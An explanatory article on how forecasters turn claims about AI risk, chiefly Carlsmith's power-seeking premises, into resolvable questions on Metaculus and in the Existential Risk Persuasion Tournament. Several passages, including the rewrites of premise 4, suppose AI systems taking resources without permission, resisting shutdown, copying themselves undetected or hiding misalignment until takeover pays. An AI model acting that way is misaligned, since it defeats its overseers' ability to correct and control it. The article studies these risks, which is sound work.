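# Turning AI Risk Premises into Resolvable Forecasting Questions

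## What makes a claim about AI risk a resolvable question?

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding later whether the answer was yes or no. Forecasters give probabilities and are scored after someone applies the rules. The US intelligence community has collected such forecasts on oil prices, naval clashes and changes of government. Over the past decade, forecasters have also addressed a harder subject, the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and ruin humanity's future. Metaculus (a public forecasting website), Good Judgment (a company with a roster of proven forecasters) and the Forecasting Research Institute (a research group that runs tournaments) have collected probabilities on parts of this claim.

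People who worry about AI rarely state their concerns in a form that can be checked. Their arguments rest on premises, claims that must each be true for the conclusion to follow. A premise such as "AI systems will seek power in high-impact ways" may be clear enough to debate, but two honest people could still disagree afterwards about whether it came true. Operationalization means replacing such a claim with one whose truth people can check by a stated procedure. The written rules for that check are the question's resolution criteria, and the resolver is the person, panel or data source used to settle the question under those rules.

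### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the version of the argument that Good Judgment later put to its forecasters. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about systems he called APS, after three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that further their objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning their models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining power over people. He called a system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives.

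His six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, yet still look attractive to deploy (40%).
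4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, in Carlsmith's sense of an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation (95%).

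The six figures multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He considered the numbers uncertain, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also treated the product as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, for instance through systems that don't meet the APS definition.

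Carlsmith did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. One person can keep a private interpretation steady, but two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. He invited others to write more precise versions, but warned that too much precision could narrow the set of scenarios that count. Rewording can also make the premises less precise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table that pairs them with looser claims, such as that some capable, misaligned systems "will seek power in order to achieve their goals". That version omits the year 2070 and the trillion-dollar figure, and the review includes a warning that the two sets of claims are not identical.

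### The parts of a question

A resolvable question needs an event, a threshold, a date, a data source, a resolver and rules for edge cases. Many questions about risk must also specify a cause. The entry for "human-machine intelligence parity" in *Dictionary v0.3.0*, a glossary that forecasters compiled around 2019, gives an example that Anthony Aguirre proposed for a Metaculus question in 2016. The event is an exam in which three expert interviewers spend two hours putting identical questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science. The threshold is that the machine outscores at least two of the students. The data source is the exam marks, and the resolver is a disinterested third party who marks blind. The edge-case rules let everyone use the internet but not consult another human.

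The entry doesn't specify a date, so each question writer supplies one. A Metaculus question used 2040, and in April 2021 its median forecaster gave a 54% chance of parity by then. The entry also doesn't specify a cause, because nobody needs to know why the machine passed.

Premise 4 does need a cause, because it covers only power-seeking that results from problems with a system's objectives. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a trading program loses money because it wrongly expected a share to rise. Its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. In another, the controller of an electrical grid has a faulty objective and cuts off one town during storms. Its behaviour is misaligned, but it is not seeking power. A resolver would have to tell such cases apart after a disaster, and Carlsmith admitted that he had no rigorous account of how to do so.

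### The clairvoyant and the score

Decision analysts test whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact, past and future, but has no judgement of her own. The question passes if she can answer it without asking what the writer meant. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the Good Judgment Project, applied this clairvoyance test to tournament questions. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that a question that passes resolves within a set time and leaves little room for debate. The question "Will AI systems seek power in high-impact ways?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which systems, how much impact, and whether a program that corners a market on its owner's orders counts as seeking power.

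A resolvable question must pass the clairvoyance test, but passing is not enough. A clairvoyant could answer "Will an AI system copy itself to an outside server by 2030 without anyone ever noticing?", but no human resolver could answer yes.

Forecasts cannot be scored unless the question has a settled answer. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. They also noted two common excuses from forecasters who seem to be wrong, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A question can rule out these excuses by setting a threshold for what counts as the event and a date by which it must happen.

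The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 30%, they score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens, and 0.64 and 0.09 if it does not. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

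The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports r has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. On an AI risk question, a forecaster who believes 5% but reports 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.0016, although the two numbers might lead a government to very different policies. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists the choice of scoring rule among ten challenges for existential risk tournaments because forecasters there must make fine distinctions among very small probabilities.

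The record behind these methods comes from short-run questions. From 2011 to 2013 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research programmes compete on more than 200 questions, most of which experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely. The Good Judgment Project won, partly by putting its top 2% of forecasters each year into teams of "superforecasters". Tetlock reported that superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary participants did 80 days ahead, but 400 days is still much shorter than the decades covered by questions about 2070.

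### How questions go wrong

Parallel, the small company that produced the glossary, lists common mistakes in *Best practices for question writing*. The most obvious is ambiguity. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means different things to different people, so a question about when it will arrive is several questions. Underspecification is subtler, because the terms are clear but the rules don't cover what happens. For example, a question might resolve yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition beats human transcribers. If the article finds that the software wins in one setting and loses in most others, the resolver has no rule to apply.

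People notice both of these problems because they end up arguing about the answer. Two other mistakes produce an undisputed answer to the wrong question. One is spurious resolution, where an event fits the question's wording but not its intent. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would have resolved yes if the US government had taken over Ford to rescue its car factories, because Ford also did research on self-driving cars. The other is the trivial pathway, where a factor irrelevant to the question's purpose decides the outcome. For example, a forecaster might try to predict when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level without hard-coded knowledge. Few people enter the yearly competition, so the forecast depends on whether anyone with money takes an interest, and hardly at all on how difficult the game is for a machine.

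A proxy is an observable event that stands in for something harder to observe. Ideally, a proxy almost certainly occurs if the thing it stands for occurs, and almost certainly doesn't occur otherwise. The Angry Birds question fails the first condition, since the technology could exist without anyone using it to build an Angry Birds player, and the nationalization question fails the second.

Badly set parameters can also make a question uninformative. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may fall long after the date for 99.999% because of one obscure job. A question on whether yearly world investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion is clear but useless, because the answer is almost certainly yes. Scoring also fails to reward honest forecasts on questions about the end of the world. If the world ends, no forecaster will be there to lose points, so the best-scoring answer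 to "Will the world end in 2024?" is the lowest probability the platform accepts.

### A shared dictionary and a panel of judges

Question writers kept solving the same problems from scratch, so in 2019 Parallel proposed two shared tools. Lagerros and Goldhaber (2019) worked with Metaculus users to standardise the meaning of AI terms in *Dictionary*. Most entries pair a definition with examples and counter-examples. Under "credible media report", a CNN story that the program AlphaGo won four of five games against the Go champion Lee Sedol counts, but a company's blog post does not. Question writers cite the version of the dictionary they used, so that later improvements to it do not change the meaning of existing questions.

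Defining a term in a dictionary still requires someone to choose its meaning. For "AGI", Parallel's list of *Open Problems* gives four approaches, from numbering the word's senses to abandoning it, without choosing one. Definitions with adjustable numbers pose a similar difficulty. One definition of high-level machine intelligence requires a computer that outperforms the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Parallel considered writing the term as a function, HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), which would make the chosen numbers visible but leave them just as arbitrary.

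The second tool was the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise who would rule on questions that no published record could settle. Suppose someone had forecast in 2000 that by 2020 a program would learn to play Othello at a superhuman level just by playing against itself. By 2020 the methods very plausibly sufficed, but nobody had bothered to build the program, so the forecast was technically wrong. A council could decide whether it was more than 95% confident that a competent team could have built it. Parallel also used a council for a question about a neural network scoring 70% on a set of high-school mathematics problems. The question could resolve yes through a reported score, a council ruling that such a model was 95% likely to be within reach, or an equally impressive result on another test.

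Having a council of experts resolve the question deals with trivial pathways, but forecasters must then predict the council's opinion, and the council needs to know more than they do. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, revived the council idea in 2023 and ran into this limit. It let a council estimate the computation used in the largest training run to date. It marked the question of extinction risk from a training run ten times the size of GPT-4's as possibly unresolvable, because a council would not necessarily have more information than the forecasters. It gave the same mark to a question on whether such a model would send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet, and called the line between resolvable and unresolvable questions fairly arbitrary. Karger and colleagues wanted to score forecasters on unresolvable questions by how well they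 predict the answers of another expert group, a method that the Forecasting Research Institute took up in its 2022 tournament.

### Rigour and relevance

All of these repairs involve a trade-off between rigor and relevance that Tetlock described in 2015. Questions that resolve cleanly and soon tend to concern small things, while the questions policymakers care about, such as the stability of the eurozone or China's intentions, can't be used in a forecasting tournament as they stand. A forecast of Spanish bond yields, for example, is easy to score, but a minister may reasonably consider it unimportant.

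*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) cites one success from the 1990s, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that a machine would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had an accepted rating scale, whereas general machine intelligence, which most other forecasters were trying to predict, had none. But the chess forecast gave readers little evidence about whether AI would be dangerous.

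Tetlock proposed asking clusters of small questions, each of which slightly shifts the odds on a large one. Karger and colleagues refined the idea into conditional trees, in which a forecaster gives two probabilities for a later event, one assuming that an earlier event happens and one assuming that it does not. In their made-up example, the probability of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI performs strongly on a programming test by 2030 and 10% if it does not. The probability is 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series.

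They measured the worth of a branching question with an "evidence ratio", which is the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by, roughly, the typical disagreement among forecasters within a branch. If forecasts on each branch had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the programming question would score about 35 / 10 = 3.5, and the baseball question would score zero. The ratio depends entirely on forecasters' opinions, so a panel that shares a mistaken theory of AI can give a useless question a high score.

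### One premise, three rewritings

Premise 4 shows what the trade-off costs in practice. In short form it reads: misaligned AI seeks power in high-impact ways.

A first rewrite adds a date and a damage threshold. *By the end of 2070, will deployed AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend have together caused more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars?* The threshold comes from Carlsmith, who compared it with the damage from Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion) and the Chernobyl accident (about $770 billion). The new wording excludes power-seeking that causes less damage, though a system that quietly gathers money and influence could matter more for human disempowerment than one that wrecks a port. It also drops the condition that premises 1 to 3 are true, which Carlsmith's 65% assumed. Without that condition, his figures give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or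 about 14%, so a forecaster who answers 14% to the rewritten question may fully agree with one who answers 65% to the original.

Nobody can observe the cause directly, so the next version asks about acts that investigators can document: *By the end of 2070, will official inquiries have found that deployed AI systems took money, computing resources or access without permission, or resisted being shut down, when no human had told them to, and that these acts caused more than $1 trillion of damage?* Investigators no longer need to establish anything about objectives, so a system that seizes computers because of an ordinary software fault now counts. Power-seeking that goes undetected does not count, and the more skilful it is, the more likely it is to go undetected. This is among the cases that worried Carlsmith, who thought that a misaligned system might behave well long after deployment, until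 open power-seeking was worth the risk.

The last version is a question that a tournament could run. *Before 1 January 2030, will an official inquiry, or two news outlets on a fixed list, report that a deployed AI system did any of these things and caused at least $1 billion of damage?* Three named researchers settle disputes, incidents on isolated test computers do not count, and the question resolves as no if an inquiry is still open on the closing date. Forecasters get a score within a few years, and they know in advance which sources and judges will determine it. However, the deadline is now forty years earlier, the damage threshold is 99.9% lower, and the question no longer requires the system to meet the APS definition.

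The remaining question is a proxy, and its value depends on how much its answer should change a forecaster's probability for the premise. Suppose she gives the trillion-dollar event a 14% chance. She thinks the billion-dollar event has a 30% chance of happening before 2030 if the larger one is going to happen, and a 10% chance if it is not. If the billion-dollar event happens before 2030, she should raise her 14% to about 33%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to about 11%. The 30% and the 10% are also forecasts, and nobody can check them before 2070.

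## How did forecasting platforms define the arrival of advanced AI and an AI catastrophe?

Two Metaculus questions about the arrival of general AI are the closest public counterpart to Carlsmith's first premise, that building APS systems will become possible and affordable. Neither requires a system to make plans or to understand power, so a date for either question is not a date for APS systems. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus who also proposed the 2016 parity exam, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* on 18 January 2020 under the username Anthony (2020). A harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August.

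Forecasters answer both questions by spreading probability over future dates. Metaculus combines their answers and publishes the median, the date by which the crowd thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

### Four tests for weakly general AI

The easier question resolves when one system can pass four tests:

- **Conversation.** The system must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest, and its organisers reserved the silver medal for a program that could fool judges in text chat.
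- **Common sense.** It must do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader who knows how the world works.
- **School mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- **Learning from experience.** It must learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

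The rules, as Our World in Data (2023) reproduced them, require a single system "applicable to many problems", so a bundle of specialised programs does not count. This requirement addresses critics' objection on Effective Altruism forums that a system could pass most of these tests without being general, because all of them except the conversation are narrow tasks. Defenders of the question argued that any single system able to do all four things could also do a great deal else.

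In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The rules require a single model to pass all four, but this is a small obstacle, since a current model could surely match GPT-3 and GPT-4 on their own tests. The SAT claim is less secure. The article gives the result as "75%", while the rules require a score at the 75th percentile of students, which is a different quantity. One version of the rules also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a developer who trains on much of the web would struggle to show that its model met this limit.

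The conversation test is the most open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus' administrators pointed out that judges in past contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, which are harder than small talk. When Mollick returned to the subject in March 2026, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) still listed the Atari game as the unmet criterion, and the question had not resolved.

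By late 2026 the main obstacle to meeting the Atari test was probably that nobody had organised it, rather than a lack of capable systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves. In this benchmark, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. That is close to the skill the Atari game was meant to stand for, but ARC-AGI-3 is a different test.

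### The model Ferrari

The harder question also has four tests. A copy of its rules on the betting site Manifold, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives them in full:

- **A two-hour Turing test.** Participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. This stands for human-level conversation under hostile probing.
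- **A model car.** With suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent. This stands for general physical skill.
- **A knowledge exam.** It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions across many subjects, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled. This stands for breadth of expertise.
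- **A programming exam.** It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, and only its first answer to each problem counts. This stands for the ability of a competent job candidate.

Here too, the system must be unified, meaning it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the parts of the car while building it.

Metaculus has amended this question. The Manifold copy, which has the older wording, requires an average of 90% on the knowledge exam and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as of 26 February 2026, requires only the 90% average. A model that averaged 92% but got 60% in one subject would have failed under the older wording and would pass under the newer one. Metaculus also removed the phrase "artificial general intelligence" from the titles of *When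 will the first general AI system be devised* and *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, though it remains in their web addresses.

AI has clearly passed the knowledge exam, one of the four tests, because the leading language models have averaged above 90% on it since 2024. The programming exam is harder to judge because the records are poor. Metaculus ran yearly questions on the best APPS score for introductory problems, which are easier than interview-level ones, and one of these resolved at 54.5%. The set closed in September 2025 and was still unresolved in June 2026. By July, AI systems had begun to complete week-long programming tasks, according to the headline of Import AI (2026). AI almost certainly has the skill now, but someone still needs to run an old benchmark and publish the score. This resembles the trivial pathway in the Angry Birds question.

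Assembling the Ferrari tests a skill that AI acquired more recently. Anthropic tried its models on a set of tasks with a four-legged robot, and Import AI compared the results. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks by itself, and people working with its help needed 181 minutes to do them all. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, finished all but one in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, failing only to reposition a ball properly. Steering a walking robot is still far from fitting small parts together with mechanical hands, but after nine months of such progress, assembling the Ferrari looks much closer than it did in 2020.

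The two-hour Turing test requires a dedicated event with a design that satisfies Metaculus' administrators. It is also a flawed measure of intelligence, because a judge can ask for something that the developer forbids its model to say, and the refusal will reveal the machine however intelligent it is.

The harder question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. For the easier question, the three vote only if people dispute a result. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI that "for me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Neither remark could settle the harder question, because a developer's statement must say that the system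 passes the question's four tests. The AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

### How the medians moved

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the first and last forecast dates for the harder question. The dates in between come from Metaculus' pages and from a July 2023 news report in The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

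| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | about 2070 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI, the easier question, moved about 25 years earlier between 2020 and 2023, then began to move later. Forecasters expected it to be two years away in December 2024, and still two years away in October 2025. The median date for the harder question was three years later in February 2026 than in February 2025.

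In 2025, forecasters moved their dates later even though AI did not get worse. They may have come to see how much the answer depended on someone running the tests and on the resolvers accepting them. If so, the later dates partly reflect when forecasters expected the tests to be run and accepted. The forecasters' uncertainty was also much wider than the single dates suggest. In October 2025, the middle half of their probability for the harder question ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

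Newcomers joined throughout, and the wording changed along the way, so the table does not track one group's opinion of one event.

### The Ragnarök chain

Metaculus' main questions about an AI catastrophe are older than either AGI question. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, began a series with the name Ragnarök, after the end of the world in Norse myth. The AI part of it is a chain:

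1. By 2100, will the human population fall by at least 10% in any period of five years or less?
2. If such a catastrophe occurs, will the cause be an "artificial intelligence failure-mode"?
3. If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the population by 95% or more?

A 10% fall in world population would now mean about 800 million deaths, and a 95% fall would leave roughly 400 million people alive. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the series' author that summarises the forecasts, defines the larger event, which he called near extinction, as a population fall of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. A catastrophe in 2095 could take until 2120 to reach the 95% mark, but Metaculus schedules the near-extinction question to resolve in June 2101.

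The conditional form separates how likely a disaster is from what would cause it and how bad it would be. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still say that AI would be the most likely cause. But the questions about cause and severity can be answered only if hundreds of millions of people die, so their forecasters will probably never get a score. The resolver would also have to decide what caused the disaster. A companion question on timing requires the disaster to be "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)", which leaves room for argument about, say, a war that people started and AI weapons made worse.

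In August 2025, Tamay's page showed a 35% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In June 2026, 468 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred. In September 2025, 309 forecasters in the same series gave a 30% chance that the population would fall by 95% after an AI catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 9% (0.35 × 0.25) for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and about 2.6% (0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30) for near extinction by AI.

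The second product depends on a figure that has varied widely. Around October 2024 the last of the three figures was 68%, on a copy of the page that listed 226 forecasters for Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, which made the product 0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68, or about 7.5%. By August 2025 the last figure had dropped to 22%, and a month later it was 30%. A swing that large on a question about the end of civilisation, among a few hundred volunteers, seems more likely to reflect a change in who took part than new evidence about AI.

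The estimates also depend on how forecasts are averaged. The figures above weight forecasters without regard to skill, but Metaculus also computed a version that gave more weight to people with good track records. According to the series, that version put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3.06% and the chance of near extinction by AI at 1.56% in June 2022. By September 2023, these had risen to 6.16% and 3.39%. A Metaculus employee warned in the comments that different people forecast on each question, so the numbers may not be consistent with each other.

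Metaculus also has a separate question on whether humans will go extinct before 2100. At one point its forecasters gave 0.5%, while the Ragnarök questions implied 3.5% for near extinction from all causes. These figures are compatible because near extinction could still leave 400 million survivors. But like any question about the end of the world, the extinction question rewards forecasts that are too low, and one user joked there about exploiting this. A commenter on the author's post thought the incentive was weak for events so far away. He estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a user would be alive in 2100, with Metaculus still running, and still care about the points. He was more worried about questions with nearer dates.

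### Quoting the numbers under another name

A common complaint about these platforms is that readers quote their numbers as forecasts of "AGI" or "doom" when the rules describe something narrower. This has happened with AGI. The Decoder ran the headline "human-like AI by 2026" in July 2023, but that date came from the easier Metaculus question, whose tests include school mathematics and an Atari game. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) presents the Metaculus numbers as a median "expert estimate" of when AGI will arrive, although anyone can forecast on the platform. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* charts Metaculus beside individual researchers as a forecaster of when AI will automate most cognitive work, although none of the Metaculus tests measures work in the economy.

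Sarma and colleagues also refer to "Metaculus community predictions for AGI", but say that the platform's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions. They think this probably makes its forecasts earlier than those of expert surveys. Manifold users seem to agree that the bar is low. A market there, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves Metaculus's harder question will not deserve the name AGI. Only seven people had traded in it, so it is weak evidence.

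The criteria are stricter in some respects, however. Most people would call a system transformative if it could do every office job, but the harder question would stay open if that system could not assemble the model Ferrari. It is also unclear whether forecasters follow the rules. Some users expect them to keep closely to the wording, while others suspect that many answer the spirit of the title. If the second group is right, a headline about "AGI" describes the crowd's opinion more accurately than the rules do, but the crowd will lose points for departing from the rules.

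The catastrophe questions are both broader and narrower than Carlsmith's premises. A 10% fall in population would be the worst disaster in modern history, but humanity could recover from it, so it need not be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense. AI systems could also take permanent control without killing anyone, which would satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise. Unless some other disaster struck, the first Ragnarök question would then resolve as no, and the other two would have no answer. Quoting 2.6% as the chance of "doom" therefore leaves out a takeover without mass deaths.

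### How far the date depends on the definition

A loose label can do harm because reasonable definitions of AGI give very different dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also report that the framing of the question can move estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

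Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared three groups of forecasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, AGI meant a system that surpasses the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, and the panel's median date was 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecast a narrower milestone for 2028, an automated coder that can replace the programmers at an AI company. Investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicted AGI in 2027 but did not define it.

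The panel's date is 17 years later than Metaculus' April 2033, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and Metaculus requires a robot. Part of the difference must come from how demanding the panel's definition is and part from who answered, but the two dates alone don't show how much each contributes. Another detailed definition, which Hendrycks and colleagues based on psychologists' tests of human ability, produced earlier dates. Eleven traders on Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released* put the chance of a system scoring above 95% on that scale at 44% by 2030 and 60% by 2032.

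### The case for a precise stand-in

The platforms' narrow definitions can be defended on the grounds that broader ones cannot be scored. Sarma and colleagues accept that "reaching AGI" cannot be cleanly resolved, so a platform that wants to ask about it has to choose something concrete and verifiable, which will be narrower. Lee contrasts "AGI 2027" with Benaich's report, which grades its own predictions every year. Of its ten predictions for the previous year, it marked two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and its rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet them all. Lee objects that no such rule can be applied to "AGI 2027", because it has no conditions to check. A commenter on the Ragnarök post defended Metaculus on related grounds, arguing that its errors are unusually visible and that other sources may have larger ones that nobody can see.

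This is a good argument for writing the tests down, and it explains why the Metaculus questions are more useful than Huang's announcement. It does not justify calling the result a forecast of AGI, and Metaculus' change of titles suggests that the site agreed. Precise definitions can also become outdated. Matthew Barnett, who writes questions for Metaculus, came to think this of an earlier definition and wrote a new one based on a long, adversarial Turing test with well-informed judges.

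Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* relies more on its creator's judgment. He wanted to avoid "getting backed into a corner" by a definition that violates the spirit of the question, and proposed to look for AI that could replace a remote worker. Passing a Turing test like Barnett's would be necessary but not enough. He also warned people not to trade until he had answered more of their questions about what would count. Anyone can check whether a robot has built the Ferrari, but traders in this market are partly forecasting its creator's opinion, and Parallel's council of experts raised the same difficulty.

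## How did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament define AI risk?

Metaculus' Ragnarök questions define a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute used almost the same threshold in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it ran from June to October 2022, but it was more selective about who answered. It recruited superforecasters and specialists, put them on teams and paid them to change one another's minds. Tetlock's research team had advertised for them that spring in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, with plans for questions about the next three years, ten years ahead, and thirty years or more ahead.

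Ezra Karger, an economist who directs research at the institute, explained the tournament's design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When he and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, the most quoted estimates of existential risk were the philosopher Toby Ord's own, from his book *The Precipice*. They wanted to know whether a large group of experts and proven forecasters would give similar estimates.

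### 169 people in four stages

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables contain AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. She almost certainly swapped the two figures, so the correct split would be 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

Karger described four stages:

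1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from any field, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise.

Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The debate ran to more than five million words.

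About 500 people had applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts. Karger called the result a convenience sample. According to a passage of the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. The superforecasters who signed up may also have been more worried than superforecasters in general, since three told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks.

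### What had to happen, and what had to cause it

Participants estimated the probability that artificial intelligence would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. For the same three dates, they also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of all humans within a five-year period. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. Participants received about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

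The threshold of 5,000 survivors, fewer than one person in a million, strongly affected the arguments. Teams with low forecasts stressed how hard it would be logistically to kill nearly everyone, and pointed out that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will fall below 5,000, but they have no bearing on whether AI systems will take control of everyone else.

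The word "cause" determines which disasters are attributed to AI, and forecasters had very different ones in mind. Hadshar's list of mechanisms from the teams' write-ups includes nanobots, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Some participants imagined a misaligned system protecting itself from being shut down, while others worried about a military that trusts its software too much and ends up in a nuclear war by accident. Carlsmith's premises would exclude the military accident, because no system in that scenario is seeking power.

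A nuclear war that AI set off might also count under the tournament's separate question on nuclear weapons. If forecasters had counted many disasters twice, the risks from single causes should add up to more than the total risk, which the tournament asked about independently. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for causes outside human control such as asteroids. These add up to 7.98%, which is less than their 9.05% median for a catastrophe from any source. For extinction, the separate risks add up to 0.47% and the total is 1%. Medians from different questions need not add up exactly, so this is weak evidence that forecasters did not count many disasters twice.

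Someone would still have to decide whether AI was the cause. For a lighter question about when an AI system will have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, Karger mentioned a panel that could decide whether this had happened. For the 2050 and 2100 risk questions, such a decision could not affect participants' earnings, because the institute's payments for those answers did not depend on the outcome.

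### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

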